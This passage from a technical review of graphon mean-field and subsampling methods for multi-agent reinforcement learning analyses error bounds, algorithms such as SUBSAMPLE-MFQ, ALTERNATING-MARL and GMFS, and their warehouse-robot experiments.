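| | 10 | −15.7 | −14.5 | −17.6 | −21.4 |
| Two communities, 0.9 and 0.4 | 2 | −13.6 | −17.7 | −16.1 | −18.4 |
| | 5 | −13.7 | −13.8 | −15.9 | −20.1 |
| | 10 | −13.6 | −13.9 | −15.5 | −14.9 |
| Decaying with distance on a circle | 2 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −17.9 | −14.8 |
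| | 5 | −9.8 | −10.8 | −12.8 | −13.0 |
| | 10 | −10.5 | −12.6 | −11.7 | −12.7 |

The published table gives QMIX's second score as +16.94, which must be a misprint because every reward in this game is a cost.

Block control came first in eight of the nine rows, but the baselines were weak. If everyone always kept their distance, the infection would die out and the cost would be at most 18.3 under any graphon. Independent PPO had a higher cost than that in five rows, and QMIX did in one. The block method was also trained for 1,000 iterations, while the others were trained for 200.

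The scores are noisy too. The number of blocks should not affect scores on the constant graphon, yet QMIX's ranged from −20.5 to −14.5. Five equal blocks cannot match the two-community graphon as two or ten can, because the boundary at label ½ falls inside the middle block, but block control scored only about 0.1 lower with five. The third graphon varies continuously, so any number of blocks leaves an error. Five blocks beat two on this graphon, and ten did slightly worse than five, which fits the trade-off but could also be noise.

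The malware game is less informative about networks because agents affect one another's costs but not one another's movements. Repairing at every step incurs a total cost of 5, and block control scored between −5.21 and −4.82. Block control came first in six of nine rows, and independent DQN came first in the other three.

### Later work with control

Mekkaoui and Pham, whose agents may respond to the whole population, bound the gap between the two values by a constant times

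Mₙ^η + ε_r + (ε_P)^η.

Here Mₙ measures how well n random samples represent a distribution over labels, states and actions, and ε_r and ε_P measure how far the network's rewards and transitions are from the graphon's. The exponent η is at most 1 and plays the same role as in Motte and Pham's bound. The label adds a dimension to the distribution, which doesn't change Mₙ's 1/√n rate for finitely many states and actions, but slows it from about 1/√n to n^(−1/3) for drones in a plane.

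They also give two ways to turn the limit's policy into one for n agents. The simpler way applies the limit's policy to the agents' actual states and labels, which works if that policy changes gradually with both. The other picks the joint action whose distribution best matches the limit's. It doesn't require the policy to change gradually, but finding that action at every step can be very hard.

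These results do not cover networks with random links, because they require interactions to change gradually with an agent's label, at a rate that doesn't depend on n. A random link can exist for one agent and be missing for the next.

### Sharper bounds without control

Sharper bounds exist for agents that follow fixed rules. Allmeier and Gast (2024), in *Accuracy of the Graphon Mean Field Approximation for Interacting Particle Systems*, study n agents with finitely many states in continuous time. An agent changes state either by itself or because of one other agent, at a rate proportional to their weight divided by n. The graphon limit is a differential equation for each label's state probabilities. They prove that the error in the agents' state probabilities at a fixed time is at most

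C_A/n + C_B · ‖Wₙ − W‖.

This is a root-mean-square error over all agents, and the constants depend on the time. The norm is the L² operator norm, which measures the root-mean-square error in the network's effect on agents. Graphs converge in this norm exactly when they converge in cut norm, though the rates may differ.

For weights taken directly from the graphon, Allmeier and Gast give an error of order 1/n. This holds for a graphon without jumps. If a jump falls inside one agent's interval of labels, that agent belongs partly to each side, and the root-mean-square error is of order 1/√n, though the average error over agents is still of order 1/n.

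For random links among n agents, the error is of order √(log n/n) with probability at least 1 − 2/n. The main term in the bound on the distance between network and graphon is √(8 log n/n). This is 0.86 for 40 agents, a weak bound because the distance cannot exceed 1. According to random matrix theory, the actual distance is about 1/√n when links exist with probability ½, or 0.16 for 40 agents, so the logarithm comes from the method of proof.

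An approximation can be accurate on average over agents but poor for a few of them. The journal version of *Accuracy of the Graphon Mean Field Approximation for Interacting Particle Systems* gives an example in its discussion of the theorem, where changing all of one agent's links barely changes the network but can greatly change that agent's behaviour.

In one simulation, jobs arrive at servers joined by random links, and each server compares its queue with that of a random neighbour and sends the job to the shorter one. For a single server, the average of 2,000 runs was very close to the limit once the network had 40 servers. For the share of servers with long queues, it was already close with 20. This difference makes sense because, across the network, one server's extra links offset another's missing ones. With 100 servers and links of probability ½, the share of possible links that exist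 has a standard deviation of 0.05 for one server but only 0.007 for the whole network.

### Why averages can be more accurate than single runs

An error of order 1/n is consistent with the 1/√n of the central limit theorem. The 1/n error is the bias, which is the difference between the average over many runs and the limit's prediction. A single run typically strays from that average by an amount of order 1/√n, and this is the fluctuation that the theorem describes.

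Suppose each of n robots is at work with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The working robots then try to keep working, and the rest stay idle. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8m, where m is the share of the whole fleet at work. The limit predicts a share of 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.198 at the next step. The true expected share is

E[m(0.9 − 0.8m)] = 0.198 − 0.8 · Var(m) = 0.198 − 0.168/n.

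Deviations of m above and below 0.3 cancel, except that the curvature of m² adds a term that depends on the variance of m, which is of order 1/n.

| Robots | Bias | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0017 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.000017 | 0.0032 |

The same reasoning applies to Allmeier and Gast's model, where the rate of a pairwise change is a product of two agents' states. The expectation of this product differs from the product of the expectations by the covariance of the two states, which is of order 1/n. They are less careful in their published proof, where they bound each agent's second-order effect by a multiple of 1/n. The sum of these bounds over all n agents is a constant. Proving the 1/n rate also requires the fact that a change in one agent's state changes the influence on any other agent by only about 1/n.

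Their simulations average thousands of runs, so they test the bias. A warehouse manager sees a single run, in which the fluctuation is usually much larger than the bias.

The value of a policy is an average over runs, so it can have the smaller error, but only if the rewards are smooth. The earlier coin-toss example, whose reward has a kink, has an error of about 0.4/√n. Hu and colleagues allow such rewards, so their 1/√n rate cannot improve in general. Their infection game has no kinks, because the chance of infection is proportional to the infected share an agent is exposed to, and the costs depend only on the agent's own state and action. The error in its value should therefore be closer to 1/n for fixed rules and weighted links.

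## Can an agent decide well after looking at only a few others?

The approximations so far replace the other agents with a distribution, but using them still requires knowing that distribution, and an exact table over the histograms of n agents still grows with n. Subsampling addresses both problems by having an agent look at k others, picked at random, and act as if they were the whole population. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy depends mainly on k and hardly at all on n.

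### A dispatcher who checks a few robots

Anand and Qu (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*, study the simplest case, where a single global agent makes all the decisions. Suppose a dispatcher runs a warehouse with two halls and can keep only one loading dock open at a time. The dispatcher's state is the open dock, and its action is the dock to open next. The n robots are the local agents, and each one's next state depends on its own state and the dispatcher's. The team's reward is the dispatcher's own reward plus the average of the robots' rewards. Anand and Qu apply the model to power demand and to queues. Their idea of looking at only a few agents comes from queueing theory, where a dispatcher compares two random queues instead of all of them.

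Suppose 600 of 1,000 robots are in hall A and the rest are in hall B. A dispatcher opens the dock in one hall, and each robot there earns 1. If the dispatcher checks 11 random robots and chooses the hall where most of them are, the choice is wrong about 25 per cent of the time. Checking 101 robots reduces this to about 1.5 per cent. Each mistake lowers the average reward per robot from 0.6 to 0.4.

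When the halls are almost equally full, mistakes are more frequent but cause smaller losses. In a large fleet, the expected loss per step is at most about 0.17/√k, whatever the split. If the robots never change halls, a fleet that starts at the worst split for a given k stays there, so no guarantee that covers every starting state can shrink faster than 1/√k. Anand and Qu state a bound of this order for their algorithm, SUBSAMPLE-Q, plus a term for the Bellman noise.

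### Learning on a small copy of the system

In SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, which Anand, Karmarkar and Qu describe in the 2025 version of their paper, the robots choose actions too. The next states follow

s_g′ ~ P_g(· | s_g, a_g) and sᵢ′ ~ P_l(· | sᵢ, s_g, aᵢ),

where g stands for the dispatcher and i for a robot. A robot's next state depends only on its own state and action and the dispatcher's state, so robots affect one another only through the dispatcher's reactions to them. This rules out the warehouse of the earlier sections, where attempts to work failed more often when others were working and crowding cut the pay. Sampling here approximates an average of individual rewards and gives the agents a picture of the population. It does not approximate any crowd effect in the transitions.

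In return, the theory needs fewer assumptions. If individual rewards are bounded, their average must change gradually with the distribution. If the robots' rule and the sequence of dispatcher states are fixed, one step cannot increase the distance between two distributions, so the theorem needs no condition like γL < 1.

The learner builds a surrogate system with the dispatcher and k robots and ignores the rest. Its reward is

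r_Δ(s, a) = r_g(s_g, a_g) + (1/k) · Σ over i in Δ of r_l(sᵢ, s_g, aᵢ),

where Δ is the set of k robots. Dividing by k instead of n keeps the balance between the dispatcher's reward and the robots' the same as in the full system.

The learner then runs value iteration on this system. As before, it estimates the Bellman operator from m simulated transitions per entry. The reward is now r_Δ, and each transition gives a new state for the dispatcher and for all k robots. The update is still a γ-contraction, so value iteration converges.

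The table can list the states and actions of all k robots, or it can store one robot's state-action pair and a histogram of the other k − 1 robots' pairs. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu estimate the sizes as |Z|ᵏ and |Z| · k^|Z|, where |Z| is the number of state-action pairs, and choose the smaller. With three states and three actions, this rule switches from lists to histograms at k = 11. But k^|Z| greatly overstates the number of histograms. For ten robots, the histogram table has only 9 × C(17, 8) = 218,790 entries, compared with 3.5 billion for lists. Histograms never need more entries than lists, because several lists can share a histogram.

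If the dispatcher also has three states and three actions, the table for k = 10 has about 2 million entries, whether the fleet has 100 robots or a million.

### Acting on fresh samples

In operation, the dispatcher picks k robots at random at every step, looks up the best joint action for them, and carries out its own part. Each robot does the same using its own state and the states of k − 1 other robots picked at random. Because the samples are new at each step, an unrepresentative sample distorts an agent's choice for only one step.

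With 1,000 robots and k = 10, the robots read about 9,000 states per step in total, nine times as many as a central counter would need to read. Sampling makes the table smaller but does not necessarily reduce communication. Rounding an exact count to the nearest histogram of k robots would give an error of order 1/k, compared with 1/√k for a random sample.

### The error bound

Write r̃ for the largest possible reward, ε for the Bellman noise, |S| and |A| for one robot's numbers of states and actions, and |A_g| for the dispatcher's number of actions. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu state that, from every starting state, the optimality gap is at most

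(r̃/(1 − γ)²) · √((n − k + 1)/(2nk)) · √(ln(40 r̃ |S||A||A_g| k^(|A| + ½)/(1 − γ)²)) + 1/(10√k) + 2ε.

A second theorem replaces the last two terms with 4/√k. It holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(100eᵏ) if the learner makes enough updates and m is large enough.

The argument has three steps:

- The Q-functions of the surrogate and the full system differ by at most 2r̃_l/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the sample and the population, where r̃_l is the largest reward of a single robot.
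- With probability at least 1 − 2|Z| · exp(−2knx²/(n − k + 1)), no share in the sample is off by more than x.
- The loss over all time is 1/(1 − γ) times the average one-step loss in the states that the learned policy visits. This is the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002).

The first and third steps each contribute a factor 1/(1 − γ). The second produces √((n − k + 1)/(2nk)). If the agents could pick the same robot twice, this factor would be 1/√(2k). Since they can't, a large sample covers more and more of the fleet and leaves less to chance. For 1,000 robots:

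| k | √((n − k + 1)/(2nk)) | 1/√(2k) | 4/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.022 | 0.13 |

The two middle columns hardly differ until the sample is a sizeable part of the fleet. The 4/√k term stays even when the agents look at everyone, because it comes mostly from the limited number of simulated transitions. Simulating more transitions would reduce it.

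The constants are large. With 1,000 robots, γ = 0.95, a maximum reward of 20, and three states and three actions per agent, no value can exceed 400, but the bound stays above 400 until k reaches about 890. For k = 10, the formula for m also requires about 4 × 10²² simulated transitions per entry in each update. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu acknowledge that the dependence on 1/(1 − γ) may be loose.

### When the samples disagree

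The proof has a more serious problem in how it combines the robots' actions. Suppose the robots can now change halls for a penalty of 0.1, and they choose at the same time as the dispatcher chooses the dock. The best plan is for everyone to meet in the fuller hall. If each hall holds 500 robots, either hall is equally good, but the agents have to agree on one.

With k = 11, about half the samples show a majority in A and about half a majority in B. Robots therefore cross in both directions, the halls stay about equally full, and only about half the robots end up at the open dock. Chance soon makes one hall slightly fuller, and the sampling rule multiplies this imbalance by about 2.7 at each step, so 1,000 robots agree after about five steps. In a larger fleet, the first imbalance is smaller, so agreement takes longer. For any fixed k, the robots lose about half of all future reward as n grows.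 So a bound that shrinks like 1/√k cannot hold for this procedure at every fleet size and starting state.

The proof does not account for this because it treats the robots' actions as the best joint action for a single sample, although each robot chooses its action from its own sample. If the dispatcher broadcast one sample to everyone, the robots would all compute the same plan. The paper's appendices include variants with shared randomness, which could work this way. SUBSAMPLE-Q avoids this problem because only the dispatcher acts.

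The first step of the proof also needs a correction. Suppose every robot starts out waiting, then goes to hall A or B on a coin toss and stays there. A system with one robot and a system with a million start from the same distribution, so the published inequality makes their values equal. But a dispatcher with one robot can always open the dock where it is, while a dispatcher with a million can serve only about half of them. With k robots, the fuller hall's share of the robots averages about 1/2 + 0.4/√k, so the small system does better than the large one by about 0.4/√k per step. A one-step comparison like Motte and Pham's bounds this extra error at order 1/√k, so the rate for the Q-function still holds, with a larger constant.

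The constant in the second step is also too small. The proof bounds the total variation distance by half the largest error in any one share, but this distance is always at least as large as that error.

### Sampling log n agents

Anand, Karmarkar and Qu point out that if k grows like log n, the table grows only like a power of log n, which they call an exponential speed-up over exact mean-field learning. With three states and actions for everyone and k ≈ ln n, the numbers are:

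| Robots | k | Table entries | 1/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 240,000 | 0.38 |
| 1 million | 14 | 16 million | 0.27 |
| 1 billion | 21 | 250 million | 0.22 |

The tables are small because they describe only k sampled robots, between 7 and 21. Using so few makes the answer approximate, with an error that shrinks like 1/√(log n). Halving the error requires quadrupling k, and because k grows like log n, that means raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand robots to a trillion. The speed-up compares this approximate method with one that finds the exact optimum for n agents.

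A larger fleet doesn't make the problem easier either. The error shrinks only because the rule calls for more work as the fleet grows. It would usually make more sense to choose k for the accuracy needed, and the work of learning then does not depend on n.

The speed-up also requires the count format. With k = ln n and nine pairs, a table of lists has n^2.2 entries, which is polynomial in n again. Adding robot types to the states can have a similar effect. With k of order log n, the method of Anand, Karmarkar and Qu can handle about log n/log log n types before the count table becomes polynomial in n.

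### Experiments with 8 and 50 agents

The first experiment has 8 robots on a 6-by-6 grid. The dispatcher earns rewards by moving up and down, and the robots earn rewards that depend on their position relative to the dispatcher. The learner uses m = 20 transitions per update. The reward rose steadily with k, and for k below 8 it was only slightly lower than the reward from value iteration on the whole system.

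It is unclear how the learner handled the larger values of k. With 36 positions and 4 moves, a robot has 144 state-action pairs, so even the count table for k = 8 would have about 6 × 10¹⁵ entries. The experiments ran on a computer with 12 gigabytes of memory, and the paper's account of the experiment doesn't mention a smaller representation.

The second experiment uses a version of the Gaussian squeeze with 8 and 50 agents, again with m = 20. Learning time rose steeply with k, and the reward for 50 agents also rose. The global state is the average of the local states, rounded up, so the agents affect one another's transitions, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

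The game is also a poor test of decision-making. An agent's action never changes any state and affects the reward only through a penalty equal to the larger of the agent's state and action. Choosing 0 is therefore optimal whatever the others do, so more accurate information about the population cannot improve an agent's choice.

Both tests are too small to show much about the rate. With 8 agents, a sample of 4 is half the population, and a handful of values of k is too few to tell whether the error shrinks as 1/√k or 1/k. Because k = n gives back the full problem, almost any reasonable method would improve as k approaches n. Testing the case that motivates subsampling, where k is far below n, requires much larger populations.

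### When only the dispatcher samples

*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) keeps the transitions and rewards of SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, but the dispatcher sees only k robots' states per step, and each robot sees only its own state and the dispatcher's. All robots follow one shared rule, so they no longer act on conflicting samples.

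Their algorithm, ALTERNATING-MARL, improves one side at a time:

1. **Dispatcher.** With the robots' rule fixed, the algorithm learns a Q-function for the dispatcher on a surrogate system with k robots.
2. **Robots.** With the dispatcher's rule fixed, it learns a better shared rule for the robots.
3. **Check.** After each of these steps, it compares the new estimated value with the old one. It rejects a new rule that is clearly worse and keeps one that is clearly better. If the difference is within a tolerance, it stops.

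The second step is difficult because the dispatcher's next move depends on k robots, so the states of the dispatcher and one robot are not enough to predict what happens next. The algorithm therefore simulates k robots together and splits each time step into k smaller ones, with one robot acting in each. The dispatcher's state updates only after the last robot has acted. A standard single-agent method can then learn from this longer sequence.

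All agents share the same reward, so every accepted improvement raises the same quantity. That quantity has an upper limit, so the process must end. Anand and Karmarkar prove that, with high probability, it ends at an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither the dispatcher nor the robots can gain more than an amount of order 1/√k by changing only their own rule.

An equilibrium can be far from the best joint plan. Suppose a robot earns 1 at the open dock in hall A and 100 at the open dock in hall B. If the robots always go to A and the dispatcher always opens A, neither side gains by switching alone, although everyone would earn 100 times as much if both sides switched to B.

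The method with the weaker guarantee uses much smaller tables. The robots follow a fixed rule while the dispatcher learns, so the table needs only a histogram of their states. With five robot states, three robot actions, five dispatcher states and actions and k = 50, it has 7.9 million entries, compared with about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ for the count table of SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. The number of simulated transitions per update grows like k² instead of k^(3.5 + |S||A|). The new bound multiplies the Bellman noise by 1/(1 − γ), a factor that the performance difference lemma requires and the earlier theorem omits.

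The tolerance in the theorem is still too large to be practical. In the main experiment, where γ = 0.95, no value can exceed 290, but the tolerance at k = 50 is about 22,000, so the algorithm would stop at the first check and return the random rules it started with. At this discount factor, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only when k is above about 340,000. Anand and Karmarkar say that their simulations do not use these constants and test only whether performance and running time increase with k.

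That experiment has 1,000 robots in five zones. The dispatcher chooses a zone to prioritise, and each robot stays or tries to move to a neighbouring zone. A robot earns 10 in the prioritised zone and at most 1 elsewhere, plus a small bonus or penalty for its move. The learner used 30 simulated transitions per update and up to ten rounds of alternation, with 15 random seeds for each k up to 50. The reward generally rose with k and then levelled off. The running time kept growing, except when the algorithm stopped early. In a sample run, a dispatcher that saw 35 robots prioritised the most crowded zone more than twice as often as one that saw a single robot.

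The robot experiment is much better evidence that small samples work than the experiments with 8 and 50 agents, because it samples only 35 robots, or 3.5 per cent of the fleet. The task also suits sampling, because the dispatcher mainly needs to know which zone is fullest, and even a rough sample usually shows that when the robots start bunched together.

A second experiment places 500 robots on a line, in two clusters with 55 and 45 per cent of the fleet, and uses neural networks instead of tables. The reward again rose with k, by smaller and smaller amounts, up to k = 75. But Anand and Karmarkar train the dispatcher's network to identify the most crowded part of the line, using correct answers taken from the full population, rather than training it on rewards. The test therefore mostly measures how well a sample identifies the larger cluster. A dispatcher that simply follows the majority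 in a sample of 75 robots is right about 83 per cent of the time.

Anand, Karmarkar and Qu also extend their analysis to infinite state spaces and to learning from recorded data. All three algorithms give every robot the same chance of being in the sample. Anand and Karmarkar note that nearby agents are often easier to observe. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues sample neighbours according to their influence rather than with equal probability.

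## How are neighbours sampled when some matter more than others?

In the simulated warehouse, a robot responds only to robots within a radius of 0.3. If the five-by-five grid runs from wall to wall, the robots stand 0.25 apart and the middle robot has four neighbours. Suppose it reads the states of eight robots picked at random, with replacement, from the other 24. Each pick has a one-in-six chance of being a neighbour, so there is a 23 per cent chance that none of the eight is.

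Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues avoid this waste with GMFS (Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling), in which each agent samples the others in proportion to their influence on it. GMFS builds on Anand, Karmarkar and Qu's SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, but it has no dispatcher, and agents directly affect one another's rewards and movements, as robots do in a crowded space.

### Drawing by weight

Agent i starts from its normalised influence weights,

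wᵢⱼ = W(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ W(xᵢ, xₘ), summed over all agents m other than i,

where xᵢ is agent i's label. These are the weights that define its neighbourhood distribution. The agent then makes k independent draws, picking agent j with probability wᵢⱼ each time, so the same agent can come up more than once. The sampled neighbourhood distribution is the histogram of the k states it finds.

In the earlier example of four robots in a row, robot 1 gives weights of 57, 29 and 14 per cent to robots 2, 3 and 4, which are working, idle and in transit. In eight draws it might pick robot 2 five times, robot 3 twice and robot 4 once. Its estimate is then 62.5 per cent working, 25 per cent idle and 12.5 per cent in transit.

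Any one estimate will usually be off, but the estimates are right on average, because the chance of drawing a robot in a given state is the total weight of the robots in that state, which is that state's share of the neighbourhood distribution. With k draws, the typical error for a state with share p is √(p(1 − p)/k), however many agents there are. For p = 0.57 and k = 8, it is about 0.175.

The labels never change, so each agent can compute its weights once in advance. After that it reads k states per step.

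### Correcting uniform draws

An agent can't always choose whom it observes. A robot might hear radio messages from random robots all over the warehouse, for example. It can still estimate its neighbourhood distribution by counting some messages more than others. If the probability of hearing from agent j is q(j), a message from j counts wᵢⱼ/q(j) instead of 1. The expected contribution of one message to the share of state s is then

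Σ q(j) · wᵢⱼ/q(j) = Σ wᵢⱼ, summed over the agents j in state s,

which is the true share again. This correction is called importance weighting. It works for any q that gives every agent with a positive weight some chance of being heard.

Both methods are therefore unbiased, but their errors differ greatly. Suppose one of the middle robot's four neighbours is working, so the true share is 0.25. Under uniform draws, a message from a neighbour has weight (1/4)/(1/24) = 6, and any other message has weight 0. With eight messages, each one from the working neighbour adds 6/8 = 0.75 to the estimated share. The estimate is 0 about 71 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is at least 0.75, and it can exceed 1, although a true share cannot. Its standard deviation is 0.42, compared with 0.15 for eight draws by weight. Uniform draws would need about 61 messages to match that.

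The correction also makes the table much larger. The factor wᵢⱼ/q(j) depends on who sent the message, so the estimate can no longer be computed from a histogram of states alone. As a baseline, Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that keeps the neighbours' identities, which needs an entry for every list of k neighbours with their states and actions. They put the table's size at (|S||A|)ᵏ⁺¹, which is 387 million for three states, three actions and k = 8. That figure leaves out the identities. Eight neighbours can be drawn from 24 robots in 24⁸ ways, which brings the total to about 4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Each further draw makes the table 216 times larger.

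When agents sample neighbours with probability proportional to their weights, each of the k draws has the same weight, 1/k. The value table therefore only needs to track how many sampled neighbours are in each state, so its size grows polynomially in k instead of exponentially. For k = 8, it has 9 × C(16, 8) = 115,830 entries.

### Unbiased shares, biased rewards

Estimates of the working share μ that average to the true 0.25 give the right average for quantities linear in μ, but not necessarily for others. The success probability of an attempt to work, 0.9 − 0.8μ, is linear, so overestimates and underestimates cancel and its average is the true 0.7.

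A working robot's reward before any penalty is 20 · max(0.4, 1 − 5μ), which falls to its floor of 8 at μ = 0.12 and stays there. The true reward at μ = 0.25 is 8. Overestimating μ still gives 8, but estimating it as 0 gives 20.

Eight draws by weight all miss the working neighbour with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent. A single hit gives an estimate of 0.125, which is already past the kink. The expected sampled reward is therefore 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.2. With uniform draws and importance weights, the samples miss the working neighbour far more often, and the bias is much larger:

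| Draws k | Expected reward, drawing by weight | Expected reward, uniform draws with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 18.6 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Exact | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The bias can only be upwards because the reward curve, which falls and then flattens, is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over noisy estimates is at least its value at the average estimate. The bias is largest near the kink. In a large neighbourhood with 12 per cent of the robots working, 24 draws give an expected reward of 10.6 instead of 8.

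In GMFS, each agent evaluates its reward at the sampled distribution, so a small sample makes a crowded place look more rewarding than it is. In the example, the sample overstates the reward by 1.2 per step at k = 8, which would add up to 24 in discounted value if the situation persisted.

### Learning on k + 1 agents

The learner never simulates the whole fleet. Its surrogate system has one focal agent and k neighbours, and each table entry Q(s, a, z) consists of the focal agent's state s, its action a and a histogram z of the neighbours' state-action pairs. To simulate one transition from an entry, the learner:

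1. reads the neighbours' states off z, which gives the state distribution g and the focal agent's reward r(s, a, g);
2. draws the focal agent's next state from P(· | s, a, g);
3. draws each neighbour's next state from its own state and action, using the same g;
4. counts the neighbours' new states to get the next distribution g′.

Suppose that, of eight neighbours, four are idle and choose to stay idle, two are in transit and choose work, and two are working and choose work. A quarter of them are working, so attempts to work succeed with probability 0.7. The four idle robots stay idle, and of the other four, on average 2.8 succeed and 1.2 end up in transit.

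The learner then runs value iteration with m simulated transitions per entry, as in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, and the update is again a γ-contraction.

The shared g in the third step, which Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues use in their mathematical analysis, is a simplification, because a real neighbour responds to its own neighbours. The wall-to-wall grid is an extreme case because it is laid out like a chessboard, where a robot on a black square has neighbours only on white squares. The middle robot's neighbours therefore never affect one another directly, but in the surrogate they crowd one another.

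Drawing with replacement causes another mismatch. If the sample contains the same working robot twice, the surrogate treats it as two robots whose states change independently. One copy can then leave work while the other stays, which is impossible in the warehouse because both are the same robot.

### Guessing what the neighbours will do

When a robot chooses its action, it knows its own state and the sampled states of its neighbours, but not their actions, because all the robots act at once. Each table entry also depends on the neighbours' actions. For eight sampled neighbours, with four idle, two in transit and two working, there are 15 × 6 × 6 = 540 possible combinations of actions.

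GMFS uses the most favourable one. The value of a situation is

V(s, g) = max of Q(s, a, z), over the robot's own action a and every histogram z whose states match g.

Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues stress that the robot has no control over z. They use the maximum to define an optimistic upper bound on the value achievable, whatever the neighbours do. In operation, each robot carries out only its own part of the best entry.

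When every robot in a warehouse is idle, the best case for any one robot is that all its neighbours stay idle permanently. It then faces the lone-robot problem from the start of this report, in which choosing work is worth 261.5 and staying idle 258.4. Apart from Bellman noise, the table contains these values for any k, so the robot chooses work. The other 24 robots make the same calculation and choose work too. About 90 per cent of them succeed, and almost every working robot then has a working neighbour and earns 8 instead of 20.

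A larger sample does not help, because the robots saw their neighbours' states correctly but were wrong about the neighbours' actions. Pásztor and colleagues also used optimism, but their algorithm tried out its optimistic plans and corrected its model with the resulting data. GMFS has no step that compares the actions assumed for the neighbours with those the neighbours' own rule would give.

The table also includes only the focal robot's own reward. If one robot in an idle warehouse goes to work and stays there, it earns 15 per step instead of 10, but each idle neighbour's reward drops from 10 to 4. If the middle robot does this, it gains 5 while its neighbours lose 24 in total. The planner in mean-field control would take that loss into account, but the reward r(s, a, g) leaves it out.

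### Acting in the real warehouse

At each step after training, every robot makes k fresh draws from its neighbours by weight, counts the states it finds, looks up the best entry for its own state and the resulting histogram, and carries out its own action.

Each robot's reward and chance of success depend on the exact neighbourhood distribution, even though the robot sees only a sample of it. Suppose the middle robot has one working neighbour and none of its eight draws picks that neighbour. The robot sees an empty neighbourhood and expects an attempt to work to succeed with probability 0.9, but the actual probability is 0.7. Sampling errors can therefore lead to worse choices, but they don't change the reward or chance of success for a given choice.

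Neighbouring robots also draw separately, so they can act on conflicting pictures of the same surroundings, as the robots in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ could.

### The warehouse experiment

Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues tested GMFS on the 25 robots with γ = 0.95. They trained it with k = 1 and with every multiple of 3 up to 24, using 250 rounds of updates and 50 simulated transitions per update. For each k they ran 30 random seeds and measured the discounted return over 100 steps.

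They report that no table entry changed by more than 0.0001 by the end of training. Fresh samples would keep shifting the values by about 0.5, so the learner must have either reused the same 50 transitions for each entry in every round or computed the expectations exactly. Reusing samples is legitimate, and amounts to solving an estimated model of the warehouse exactly.

To keep the tables small, they stored histograms of the neighbours' states only:

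| k | State histograms, C(k+2, 2) | State-action histograms, C(k+8, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 165 |
| 8 | 45 | 12,870 |
| 24 | 325 | 10,518,300 |

Each histogram needs nine entries, one for each combination of the robot's own state and action, so the largest table has 2,925 entries. Training at k = 24 took about 440 seconds. Because the histograms store only the neighbours' states, the method also needs a rule to supply their actions, which the published description of the experiment does not give.

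The return rose with k until about k = 8, then levelled off close to its value at k = 24. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as near-optimal performance from a small sample of the population.

The curve levels off early in this warehouse because a working robot's reward depends only on whether any of its neighbours is working. One working neighbour out of four is a share of 0.25, which is past the kink in the reward, and the shares for robots at the edges and in the corners are larger still. A working robot therefore receives 20 if none of its neighbours is working and 8 otherwise. The chance of missing a single working neighbour out of four is 42 per cent with 3 draws, 18 per cent with 6 and 7.5 per cent with 9, which matches where the curve flattens. A reward that depended on the exact share would probably need larger samples.

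### Why k = 24 is not an exact count

Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues treat k = 24 as the exact solution without sampling, because each robot has 24 others to observe. But each robot samples with replacement, and only from its neighbours. On the wall-to-wall grid, a robot has four neighbours in the interior, three at an edge and two in a corner. If the robots instead stood at the centres of 25 equal cells, they would be 0.2 apart and diagonal neighbours would also count, giving each robot at most eight.

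Drawing 24 samples from four neighbours gives a noisy estimate of the share that are working. If one of the four is working, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.09 and equals the true share, 0.25, only 19 per cent of the time. Reading each neighbour once would give the exact share from four observations. It would also need a smaller table, with 198 entries, because the exact neighbourhood distributions of all the robots on this grid take only 22 different values.

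The surrogate system is also wrong at k = 24, because it has 24 neighbours where a real robot has at most four. If all of a robot's neighbours are working and choose idle, each one stays at work with probability 0.1. All of them leave 66 per cent of the time when there are four, but only 8 per cent of the time when there are 24. If the robot itself is still working, its expected reward at the next step, before any penalty, is 15.9 in the warehouse and 11.6 in the surrogate. For a robot with four neighbours, k = 4 would give the right figure. The result at k = 24 therefore comes from the same approximate method with a larger sample, and a return close to it is not evidence of being close to the optimum.

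A better baseline is a simple rule under which every robot stays idle. If all 25 robots also start idle, each earns 10 per step, for a discounted return of about 199 over 100 steps at γ = 0.95. A different starting state would lower this by only a few points. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues plot returns between roughly 50 and 90 for all values of k. Unless the plot scales rewards differently from the published formula, the trained robots earned less than half of what they would have earned by staying idle.

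Sampling error cannot explain a gap that remains at k = 24. Robots that go to work for their own reward, but reduce their neighbours' rewards by more than they gain, would produce such a gap at any sample size.

The warehouse is also too small to need sampling. Drawing neighbours by weight saves effort when an agent has many more neighbours than it can observe, such as a vehicle influenced by hundreds of others on the same stretch of road. With k = 8, the vehicle would make eight observations instead of hundreds, and the typical error in any share would be at most 0.18.

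## What if the network is sparse or unknown?

Whether a graphon suits a warehouse depends on how the warehouse grows. Suppose robots respond to others within a radius of 0.3, as in the simulation. If the operator packs 2,500 robots onto the floor that held 25, a robot in the middle has nearly 700 neighbours instead of four, and a graphon describes the network well. If the operator instead extends the floor and keeps the spacing, the robot still has four neighbours however large the fleet becomes, and a graphon describes the network poorly.

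### Why the limit is zero

If each agent has ten neighbours regardless of the number of agents n, the step graphon is 1 on a share 10/n of the unit square and 0 elsewhere. Its cut norm is therefore 10/n, which is 0.4 for 25 agents and 0.01 for 1,000. As n grows, the networks converge to the graphon W = 0, under which no agent affects another.

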